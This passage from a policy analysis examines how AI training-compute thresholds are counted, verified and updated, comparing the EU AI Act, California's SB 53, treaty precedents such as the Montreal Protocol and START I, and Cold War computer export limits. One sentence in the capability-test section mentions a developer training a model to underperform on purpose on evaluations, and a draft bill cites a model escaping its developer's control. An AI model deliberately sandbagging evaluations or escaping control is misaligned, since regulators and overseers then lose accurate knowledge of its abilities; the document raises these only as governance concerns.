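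Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice between them can decide a model's status. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run, 5 × 10^23 for fine-tuning and 2.5 × 10^24 to generate private, reusable training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule and 8.5 × 10^24 under Erben and colleagues' rule. The Commission exempts generated data that are publicly accessible, because others may be unable to tell them apart from ordinary public text. Read literally, this exemption would let the developer get below the threshold by publishing the data. A developer who buys private data from another firm may have trouble calculating the total, because the seller may not reveal how many samples it threw away.

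**Distillation.** When a small model is distilled from a large one, the European Commission leaves the large model's training compute out of the small model's total, even if the large model took a hundred times as much. Counting it would give almost every distilled model a very high total, including some quite weak ones. But another passage in the Commission's guidelines treats everything a developer does after the main training run as further development of the same model, and lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from another. If a company distils its own largest model, lawyers could argue that the small model is separate and has its own low total, or that it is a version of the large one and shares its legal status.

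**Merged models.** Developers sometimes average the parameters of several models or use existing models as components of a larger one. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, adding their compute gives 10^26. When the result is a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest total, here 10^25, because combining models mostly draws on abilities they already have. They admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute, but had seen no sign of it. A ban line would give developers more reason to try. The Commission's guidelines require adding the totals, which is harder to exploit but overstates the capability of many merged models.

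**Abandoned runs.** Almost everyone would leave out failed experiments, since they add nothing to the finished model except what its developers learned. The exemption is fair, but applying it requires knowing what happened to the results. If a developer restarts from the parameters of a failed run, the European Commission's rule on reusing existing parameters adds the earlier compute to the total. An inspector who sees thousands of chips busy for two months can't tell from the outside whether the run failed, as the developer claims, or produced a model.

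### Models that keep changing

The European Commission starts counting at the main training run and treats later work by the same developer as part of the same model, before and after release. This stops a developer from calling every update a new model and restarting the count at zero. It also means a model can cross a threshold years after its release. A model that starts at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and receives updates that use 10^23 FLOP a month would reach 10^25 FLOP after five years. If the threshold triggers reporting, the developer would then notify the authorities. If models above the threshold are banned, the developer would have to stop updating a model that people might depend on, perhaps including updates that make it safer, or replace it with a new one.

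Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. Under the guidelines, that company normally takes on a developer's responsibilities for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission chose a proportion because changing a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one. It expected few modifications to exceed the threshold at first.

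If a company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model already classed as a systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Like START I's fixed warhead numbers, this is an agreed figure used in place of an unknown one. It can produce odd results. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify Llama would be well below the limit if it knew Llama's original compute, but above the limit if it had to use the substitute.

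The one-third rule also allows a model to pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP without any one company crossing a line that applies to it. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is about 1.2 × 10^25, but the first company is below the threshold and the second has added less than a third of the original compute. The Commission calls the one-third figure an indicative criterion and could still intervene, but a treaty that banned models above 10^25 would need a rule that didn't depend on who did the training. DeepSeek's R1 suggests how much a smaller modification can matter. Its post-training took only about a quarter as much compute as training V3, so a different company could have done it without reaching one third.

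Erben and colleagues would go further in ignoring small additions. They would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together take less than 20 percent of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. This is a sensible way to save paperwork, but R1's post-training was right at that limit.

### California's definition

California's SB 53 covers the same question in two sentences. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model. The law gives no formula or margin of error and doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or merging. In the earlier example of a developer with private synthetic data, California would probably count 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP where the Commission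 counts 1.1 × 10^25, although a lawyer could argue that generating the data was part of the original training run.

The two laws also differ on whether they count integer operations, which work on whole numbers, along with floating-point operations, which work on numbers with a movable decimal point. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that both Executive Order 14110 and California's vetoed SB 1047 counted the two kinds together. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. The Commission's instruction to treat all precisions alike doesn't clearly extend to integers, so a developer who did most of a training run in integers could claim a very low total under the Act. A court might well reject the claim, but careful treaty drafters would include integer operations explicitly.

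SB 1047 had a separate test for modified models, which covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is close to Europe's one-third rule. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, Europe's threshold would be ten times higher, while SB 1047's would have stayed the same. SB 53 has no separate test and adds the compute used for modifications to the total. That looks like the safest choice for a treaty, because the total then reflects all the training a model has had. But SB 53's wording could be clearer about whether a company must include compute that someone else used on the earlier model.

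### What a rival could check

The European rules are clear enough for a company that is trying to obey them, and they suit a regulator that can demand documents, question the developer and impose fines. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Rival states would be unlikely to accept such a court over a limit they considered vital to their security, so they would need rules that left much less to a developer's "best judgement".

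They would also need to check one another's figures, and the two counting methods reveal different information. The hardware method relies mostly on a cloud company's billing records, but its figure covers everything the chips did and can't separate a training run from failed experiments or other work on the same chips. The model method can separate them, but it needs the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which companies guard closely. Every exemption in the counting rule therefore makes the total depend more on information that outsiders can't see. For this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as regulators' main method and advise against exempting particular techniques. With such exemptions, a developer might have to run exempt and non-exempt work on separate chips to prove which was which.

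Comparing the two estimates is useful for catching mistakes but is a weak check for fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach, a threshold that would miss a developer that had understated its compute fivefold. Records from a cloud company are harder to fake, but they give only an upper limit on the size of a run. A developer can also split its work between several cloud companies or use its own data centre. Some of the largest developers in China and the United States own their data centres, so the company holding the records would be the one under suspicion.

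Inspectors could also estimate a model's training compute from its performance. This would flag models that perform much better than their declared compute suggests, but better training methods can also produce that gap. DeepSeek-V3, for example, would have looked suspicious because it performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B with much less compute. American officials made a similar mistake when they overestimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests by using a curve fitted to Nevada rock. An efficient developer could be wrongly accused of underreporting its compute, and might have to reveal its methods to clear itself.

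A treaty could avoid some of this by copying START I and giving up accuracy. The parties could multiply the number of chips in a cluster by their peak speed, the length of the run and a fixed utilisation, such as 60 percent, regardless of what the developer achieved. Under that rule, Llama 3.1 405B would count as 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25 if its run lasted 68 days. Inspectors would need to know what chips were in the building and when they were running, but they wouldn't need to see the model or its training data.

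Developers with low utilisation would lose part of their allowance, and failed runs would count against it. The total would be an even rougher guide to capability than the European one. The parties might accept that, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to count a bomber full of bombs as one warhead. They would still have to let foreign inspectors into data centres, or trust recording devices built into the chips. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for such devices was not yet available. Even with inspections, the count would cover only the data centres that inspectors knew about.

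## Who can change the number, and how quickly

A treaty's limit on training compute would go out of date however the parties counted operations, so somebody would need the power to change it. The usual model for this is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can tighten the limits for everyone, including those that disagree, without another round of ratification.

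### How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each group of chemicals a country may produce and consume. To calculate a group's total, it multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's "ozone-depleting potential", which is the damage a tonne does to the ozone layer relative to a tonne of CFC-11, a once-common refrigerant. Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust these potentials and the size and timing of the cuts in production and consumption.

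A proposed adjustment must reach all parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must first seek consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party and takes effect six months after the United Nations formally notifies them. A state that voted against it can avoid it only by leaving the protocol, which requires a year's notice.

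The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original text required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties replaced that with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. They have always reached consensus, so nobody knows how a large country would react to losing a vote. Expert panels must reassess the evidence at least every four years, which also helped the parties adjust the limits.

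Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment speeds up a commitment that a state has already made, while a new chemical may affect an industry that the state never agreed to restrict. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to add HFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many uses but are powerful greenhouse gases. The United States ratified it six years later.

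Under a compute treaty with the same rules, the parties could quickly lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. They could not so easily start counting inference, or replace the threshold with a test of what models can do, because those changes would create new obligations. Drafters could avoid part of this problem by copying the adjustable weights. For example, they might count an operation spent on reinforcement learning as several ordinary ones and let the parties change the multiplier as evidence came in, but they would have to think of the category before signing.

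Shipping treaties such as the main convention on safety at sea use another shortcut, called tacit acceptance. An amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then.

The United States and China seem unlikely to let a majority of other countries reset a limit on their most advanced technology. One way to reassure them comes from the 1987 version of the ozone rules, which required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave the largest consumers a collective veto. Weighting votes by computing capacity would give the countries with the most chips a similar veto, though smaller countries might then see little point in joining.

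Nuclear rivals have been more cautious. Under START I, a joint American and Soviet commission could agree on technical changes without ratification, but only if the changes did not affect the parties' substantive rights and obligations. Changing the limit of 6,000 warheads would have required an amendment that both countries ratified.

In 2006 a US federal appeals court refused to enforce limits on the pesticide methyl bromide that the Montreal Protocol's parties had agreed on after the United States joined. The judges worried that enforcing such decisions automatically would give lawmaking power to an international body. The case concerned exemptions rather than adjustments under Article 2(9), but it suggests that if foreign governments could help change a compute threshold, Congress would need to provide for such changes in advance.

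### Europe's duty to update 10^25

The European Union's procedure for changing its compute threshold is the closest to the Montreal Protocol's, since one institution can change the number for 27 countries. Article 51(3) of the AI Act obliges the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as a statutory duty. The text published by the AI Act Service Desk lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as developments that might require a change. But the article sets no date for a review, so the Commission largely decides when the duty applies.

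The Commission changes the number through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers delegated by the European Parliament and the member states. It must first consult experts from every member state, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. It then adopts the act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. Either body can object within three months and can extend that period by another three.

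A majority of the Parliament's members or a qualified majority of governments in the Council can block the act, but neither institution can rewrite it. If neither blocks it in time, the new number becomes law throughout the EU, including in countries whose governments disliked it. The process should take four to seven months from a finished draft. The Commission holds this power for renewable five-year terms, the first of which began in August 2024, and the Parliament or the Council can revoke it at any time.

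In their 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it twice a year. They thought 10^25 covered too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. At each review, the Commission would consider how many models the threshold covered, how much recent models had improved, and what was known about efficiency. Because the compute used in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, the threshold would have to allow for it to roughly double between reviews.

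Frequent changes cause problems for developers, who may spend two to six months on a training run and don't want the rules to change halfway through. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding projected ranges for future thresholds and keep an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs. They also warn that companies could time their training runs, or what they disclose, around a known review date. In their summary they recommend the two reviews a year, but in the body of the study they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert office, which could build up expertise and follow trends that occasional reviews might miss. Companies could try to manipulate that process too, and they would get less warning of changes.

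The study does not represent the Commission's position, and the Commission was slow to adopt one. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Inside the EU’s headache to designate AI models ‘with systemic risk’* that reinforcement learning and cheaper training were already undermining the threshold in February 2025, before the rules applied. That July, he reported that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans in September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who has often warned about the dangers of AI, also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of risk.

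The Commission preferred to keep the issue separate from the Digital Omnibus, its wider simplification of digital law. When the Commission presented that package in November 2025, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that it had missed a chance to raise an "outdated" threshold, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission then included a review of the threshold in its priorities for 2026, judging by the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still had not committed to an update.

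The omnibus became law in July 2026 without changing the threshold. In late November the AI Act Service Desk still displayed 10^25, with no sign of an amendment. Three years after negotiators chose the figure, the Commission had apparently not changed it, despite a legal duty to keep it current, expert advice to raise it tenfold and pressure for an increase from the two largest member states.

Nobody had used a veto to stop it. The Commission may have wanted to settle enforcement before changing who was covered, since its power to fine developers began only in August 2026. It may also have doubted that 10^26 would stay right for long enough to justify the change. A fast legal procedure made little difference while the Commission held back. A treaty body could also do nothing unless the treaty set dates for decisions.

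### California's recommendations and Biden's order

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, including the definition of a frontier model that contains the 10^26 threshold. The department can only make recommendations, and the legislature has to pass another law to change the number. That law would normally take effect the following January, so a recommendation made at the start of 2027 could change the threshold in 2028 at the earliest.

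In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written before the legislature passed SB 53, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) urged the state's expert working group to put more emphasis on updating. They called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and expected any law without it to stop covering the right models. They said legislators resist it because companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will stretch its powers, and agencies may lack the expertise to choose a sensible number.

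The proposal includes a purpose clause, a sentence in the law that limits later updates. It might allow an agency to cover only the most advanced models in some field, or only models that substantially increase a named risk. The choice would matter a great deal in a treaty, because the first wording would usually lead the agency to raise a compute threshold over time, while the second could require it to lower one.

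President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the easiest of these instruments to update. It told the commerce secretary to define which models had to be reported and to revise the definition regularly, with a threshold of 10^26 operations applying until the first definition was issued. The secretary could change the number without Congress. Because Congress had not passed the order itself, President Trump could revoke it on his own, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

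A treaty would not fully avoid that problem. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress, after giving the six months' notice that the treaty required. Easy revision helps when a government wants to keep a limit but change the number, not when it no longer wants the limit.

### What a delay costs

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a number that stays the same for two years shifts in meaning by a factor of 36. A developer with just under 10^25 FLOP could then train a model that would earlier have needed 3.6 × 10^26. To go on excluding the original level of capability, the parties would have to cut the threshold to about 2.8 × 10^23. Here are the corresponding shifts for some of the delays already described, at two of the published rates of efficiency growth:

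| Delay | Example | Shift if efficiency grows 3× a year | Shift at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Gap between the reviews that Erben and colleagues propose | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | Shortest usual time for a Montreal adjustment | 3 | 6 |
| 3 years | Europe's 10^25, December 2023 to December 2026 | 27 | 216 |
| 6 years | American ratification of the Kigali Amendment | 729 | 46,656 |

The longer procedures are too slow at either rate of efficiency growth. Even with a one-year procedure, a number that is right when proposed will be three to six times too high when it takes effect. The parties would have to base the number on a forecast of the technology, and estimates of efficiency growth are too uncertain for them to do that with much confidence. The United States had similar trouble with its limits on computer exports, which it revised repeatedly as ordinary machines got faster.

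These figures apply only to a threshold meant to mark a level of danger, not to one meant to pick out the leading models.

### Raise it or lower it

The Montreal Protocol's parties rarely had to argue about whether to tighten its limits, because evidence of ozone damage grew stronger and industry found substitutes. They argued about how fast to tighten them and who should pay. Nearly every adjustment made the limits tighter.

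Parties to a compute treaty could disagree about whether the number should rise or fall. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, because smaller training runs can then produce models capable of the same harm. Limited staff is a reason to raise it, because a regulator that can examine twenty models a year gains little from a list of several hundred. Society's growing ability to defend itself may be another reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues treat lowering the threshold as a last resort, because it would then cover many old models. They would rather use other legal powers against small models that catch up.

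That is reasonable advice for the EU, which has those other powers, but it would not help parties to a ban that consists only of a number. The ban would allow more dangerous models every year if they left the number alone, and it would weaken faster if they raised the number to keep the list of affected developers short.

National interests make agreement harder still. A reporting threshold most burdens countries whose companies are just above it, so each government has a reason to want the threshold slightly above the compute used to train its own companies' largest models. The French and German position in 2025 fits that pattern. In a treaty between two rivals, if one government wants a higher number and the other wants a lower one, each can block the other, and the old number stays in force even though both think it is wrong.

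### Anthropic and David Sacks

The same disagreement arose in Washington in 2026. In June the AI company Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal law that would cover developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. To be covered, developers would also need annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

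Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require covered developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire outside evaluators. Crossing 10^25 FLOP would trigger these duties but would not by itself stop anyone from training or releasing a model. The proposal also asks for government authority to block dangerous deployments.

By the autumn Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Under the draft, only the Department of Commerce could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon,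 a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, objected to the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a post on 17 October, he asked whether that was still the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November he argued the threshold was about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models. He said that smaller firms would find the costs harder to absorb than large laboratories would, which could strengthen the companies already ahead.

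Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, and 10^27 is a plausible figure for the largest runs of 2026, though developers publish too little for outsiders to be sure. His claim about small firms is weaker. Under the June framework, a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no duties, however much compute it used. His word "eventually" is partly justified, because the revenue threshold would rise automatically only with inflation, while AI revenues have been growing much faster than prices. The agency could choose to correct for this in its yearly review. Even without a correction, a company that earns $500 million a year from AI is much larger than an ordinary start-up.

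The two sides also used the number for different purposes. Anthropic based its scope on the amount of compute it believes is needed to train a potentially dangerous model, and it expects that amount to fall. Sacks wanted a threshold that covers only the leading companies. Someone could accept all of his figures about the frontier and still want a threshold of 10^25 FLOP or lower, because a model can be dangerous without being among the largest. DeepSeek's R1 took well under 10^25 FLOP to train, so even Anthropic's threshold would not have covered it.

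The companies' incentives matter more here than where the two men work or used to work. Anthropic would have to follow its own proposed rules, but it can afford to, while rivals with less money might struggle. That is a fair reason to examine the size test closely, though it is little help in deciding which number is right.

### Lines tied to the largest run

If governments can't agree on new numbers, they could write a rule that updates the threshold automatically. Erben and colleagues consider a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. If a later run used 4 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26, and a developer whose model had used 2 × 10^26 would lose its duties even though it had changed nothing.

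Tying the threshold to the largest known training run keeps the list of covered models fairly short without a vote or review. It also makes planning harder and gives the leading developers influence over everyone's obligations, because they can choose when to reveal the size of their runs. Tying the threshold to the overall trend in frontier compute would reduce the effect of any single announcement. Erben and colleagues consider the most serious weakness to be that a model can become more capable without using more compute, and neither version addresses this. As the largest runs grow, the threshold rises and efficient models fall further below it.

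A threshold set as a fraction of the previous year's largest training run can't serve as a ban. Suppose nobody may train a model with more than a tenth of the compute used in that run. If everyone obeys, the next year's largest run is at most a tenth as big, so the limit falls at least tenfold every year until it prohibits almost all training.

A ban could instead follow a timetable, as the Montreal Protocol's original cuts did. The parties might agree that the limit falls threefold every year unless they decide otherwise. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the limit would be 32 times too high after five years, compared with 7,776 times if it had stayed fixed. But if efficiency improved by only 10 percent a year, as the most sceptical reading of the evidence implies, the limit would be about 150 times too low after five years. The main advantage is political, since the limit would keep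 falling during a deadlock and a government that wanted a looser one would have to negotiate.

### Tests of company size

Anthropic's proposal uses company size to reduce the pressure to raise the compute threshold. California's SB 53 similarly reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As efficiency improves, small companies and universities will train more models above 10^25 FLOP, and a size test exempts them without raising the threshold. Companies already keep audited accounts, so regulators can check revenue more easily than a training run.

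Making the developer responsible also helps with models that fall just below a compute threshold. Under Anthropic's framework, a covered company's risk reports would include all the models it offers to outside customers. If the company distilled a large model into a small one, lawyers would have less reason to argue about whether to count the small model's compute separately.

A threshold based on the developer's size can miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. Weil and colleagues prefer compute thresholds to developer-based ones, at least for now, because the risks come mainly from what the model can do. They would give small firms a specific exemption or lighter duties instead. Anthropic requires a developer to meet both tests, so the size test can only remove developers from the law's reach, and a capable laboratory with little revenue and a modest budget would have no obligations.

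In a treaty the gap would be larger. A military laboratory has no revenue, and its research budget may be secret. A government could also divide a programme among several institutions that each spend less than the limit. Currency values and accounting rules differ between countries, and a spending limit goes out of date as an industry grows, so the parties would have to revise the limit in dollars as well as the one in operations. A size test works best where one tax authority can see the accounts and the state's own laboratories are not the main concern.

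### Designation below the line

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the European Commission should consider before it designates a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. Developers of models above the threshold may try to show that their model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, according to Pinsent Masons.

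With both powers, the Commission can correct individual mistakes without changing the number, so the long delay over Article 51(3) is probably less harmful than it looks. But each correction takes staff time, and designation works only after someone notices the model. If the model's parameters are public by then, people may have downloaded thousands of copies. In 2026 the Commission also put the rules on criteria for designating models on a list of lower-priority work, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

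Rival states would have to decide who designates models. If a majority of members could do it, they might single out a country's best laboratory for political reasons. Each member would protect its own companies if it had a veto. Designation could still be useful for reporting, where a designated model would face only an extra evaluation. It would come too late for a ban, because a model has to exist before anyone can judge it on these criteria.

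### Tests of capability

A threshold based on what a model can do would address the danger more directly. Weil and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter, then capability tests to decide which of the selected models need closer control. They argue that capability tests track risk better and need less updating, since a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon remains relevant whether training took 10^26 FLOP or 10^23. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

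The EU has technically had a capability threshold from the start. The AI Act's underlying test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and exceeding the compute figure only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act. Until it does, the compute figure mostly determines which models meet the test, because a company can calculate it without guessing how officials will interpret "high impact".

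Capability tests also need revision, because models soon become too capable for them and developers can train on published questions until a high score means little. Keeping the questions secret prevents such training, but rival governments would then have to trust whoever kept them. Results also depend on which tools and how much reasoning the testers allow. To stay below a threshold, a developer could train its model to do badly on the test, which would be harder to detect than an undeclared data center.

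A ban on training again has a timing problem, because a full test needs a finished model. The parties could reduce the delay by requiring developers to pause at set amounts of compute, test the unfinished model and continue only if it passed. They would still have to set the first pause at some number of operations, and lower that number as smaller runs produced more capable models. Post-training could also bring out a skill that the paused model had not shown.

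## Export limits on computer performance, the closest precedent

Since the Cold War, governments have limited how fast a computer their companies may freely sell to rivals, and have repeatedly raised those limits as ordinary computers improved. The limits apply to a computer's speed, in operations per second, rather than the total number of operations in a training run. They also restrict only trade, so a laboratory in a country that sets the limit can own a computer of any speed.

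### CoCom and the "red line"

For more than forty years, Western governments coordinated their exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. CoCom had no treaty behind it and relied on each member to write the agreed limits into its own law. In July 1984 it raised the limit on computers to a "processing data rate" of 48 million bits per second. A newspaper report at the time, *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*, put the increase at 50 percent. In January 1985 the United States stopped requiring export licenses for small computers below 2 million bits per second. *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S* (Lachica, 1985) lists the Apple II and Radio Shack's TRS-80 among them.

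American officials disagreed about what the figure of 48 meant. In *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, Defense Department officials describe it as a "red line" above which sales of mainframes were effectively banned. Commerce officials reply that CoCom had explicitly rejected a red line and that the figure only triggered closer scrutiny, which would make it something close to a reporting line.

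By 1990 personal computers were on sale all over the world, and the Soviet bloc was breaking up. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Modifications of Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1990) announced a White House proposal to free computers up to 275 million bits per second for export to all destinations, nearly six times the 1984 limit. In May 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets* reported that a new CoCom list would free most of the computers that American companies had for export. It is hard to say how much of this change came from better computers and how much from a reduced Soviet threat.

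The limit on supercomputers had a more purely technical problem. American agencies applied special controls to any machine capable of 100 million floating-point operations per second, and experts expected desktop computers to pass that speed in 1991. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) warned that the number of sites to police would rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands, more than any agency could handle.

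The panel recommended a limit that changed as the technology advanced, perhaps by covering a fixed percentage of the most powerful machines. Hooker proposed much the same for AI models 33 years later. The panel also wanted controls on each product to expire after a set period unless an agency objected. The period would be ten years for a machine costing $1 million or more and two years for one costing $4,000 or less.

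### How MTOPS worked

In the 1990s the standard measure was "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out the calculation in three steps. The manufacturer worked out how fast each processor could calculate, adjusted that rate for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the results for all the processors. The adjustment was:

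theoretical performance = calculating rate × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

The measure counted a 64-bit operation in full and a 16-bit operation as half. If a processor could do four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation, its score doubled, even if its owner needed only 64-bit operations. *Export Controls* (1998), from the congressional audit agency now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cautions that the measure showed a machine's raw speed, not how well it would run a given application.

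In February 1994 the United States raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS, after agreeing the figure with Japan. It was already seeking a higher limit of 2,000. CoCom closed that spring and was replaced in 1996 by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum in which governments set common limits by consensus and apply them through their own laws. The United States also divided the world into four tiers and set separate limits for each. The third tier, of about fifty countries, included China, Russia, India and Israel.

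| Date | Measure | Limit | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Processing data rate, million bits per second | 48 | CoCom exports to the Soviet bloc |
| 1990 | Processing data rate | 275 | US proposal for all destinations |
| Until February 1994 | MTOPS | 195 | US definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | MTOPS | 1,500 | US definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | MTOPS | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilians | US exports to the third tier |
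| August 2000 | MTOPS | 28,000 | US exports to the third tier |
| 2001 | MTOPS | 85,000 | US exports to the third tier |
| January 2002 | MTOPS | 190,000 | US exports to the third tier |
| April 2006 | Adjusted peak performance, weighted teraFLOPS | 0.75 | Wassenaar limit, adopted in US rules |
| October 2022 | Speed × bit length | 4,800, with chip-to-chip links of 600 gigabytes per second | US exports of AI chips to China |
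| October 2023 | Total processing performance | 4,800, or 1,600 if the chip is dense enough | US exports of AI chips to China and some other countries |
| January 2026 | Total processing performance | 21,000, with memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second | Chips for China below both figures qualify for case-by-case review |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise in the limit over eight years. The limit went from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS, growing about 2.4-fold a year, or doubling roughly every ten months. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first defined a supercomputer and the last applied only to the third tier. Even so, the largest AI training runs have grown faster, at four- to fivefold a year, so a compute threshold tied to them would have to rise faster too.

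### Ordinary machines and linked machines

President Clinton raised the third-tier limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, mainly because his administration expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be common early the next year. But GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had already linked ordinary computers into clusters rated at up to 70,000 MTOPS. Universities were building clusters from standard parts, and so was a research centre in India. Each computer in these clusters was below the limit, so exporters didn't need a licence for any of them.

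GAO concluded that controlling individual machines could not keep countries from getting high performance. That is probably right, although a cluster of linked computers was not as good as a purpose-built machine of the same rating. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best comparable machines. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to run than to build, because operators had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software normally automated. The limit could not prevent China or India from obtaining high performance, but it did make doing so less convenient.

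President George W. Bush's increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 had weaker support. An industry coalition had asked for it, and the administration told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. GAO contacted all ten that spring and found that only Unisys was making one. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply, but it defended its review as thorough. The State Department argued that clusters had made control impossible anyway. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 was less pessimistic, finding that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer.

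The United States also made that increase without the consent of the other Wassenaar members, whose limit remained at 28,000. For a time, American companies could therefore sell, without a licence, computers nearly seven times as fast as their competitors could. State Department officials worried that this would make later agreements harder to reach. Requiring consensus doesn't guarantee a common limit if one powerful member can act alone.

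### Replacing the measure

Governments changed the performance limits much faster than they changed the measure, MTOPS. At a Defense Department meeting in December 1997, officials, academics and manufacturers found that the performance of delivered computers could differ from their MTOPS ratings by a factor of two. They warned that rapid changes in technology might soon widen the gap. By the end of 2000, officials and manufacturers were telling GAO that MTOPS was outdated and invalid. The measure depended too heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast the machine could fetch data from memory.

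The alternatives also had problems. Counting processors was simple, but the industry could not agree on what counted as a processor. A standard speed test would have measured something closer to real work, but its results changed with the operating system, and designers could have tuned their machines around it. Another idea was to control every computer fast enough for the public list of the world's 500 most powerful. A 1998 law also referred to composite theoretical performance by name, and the Commerce Department said that Congress would have to amend it before officials could drop MTOPS altogether.

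The replacement, adjusted peak performance, came into American rules in April 2006. It counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more and gives each processor a weight:

adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

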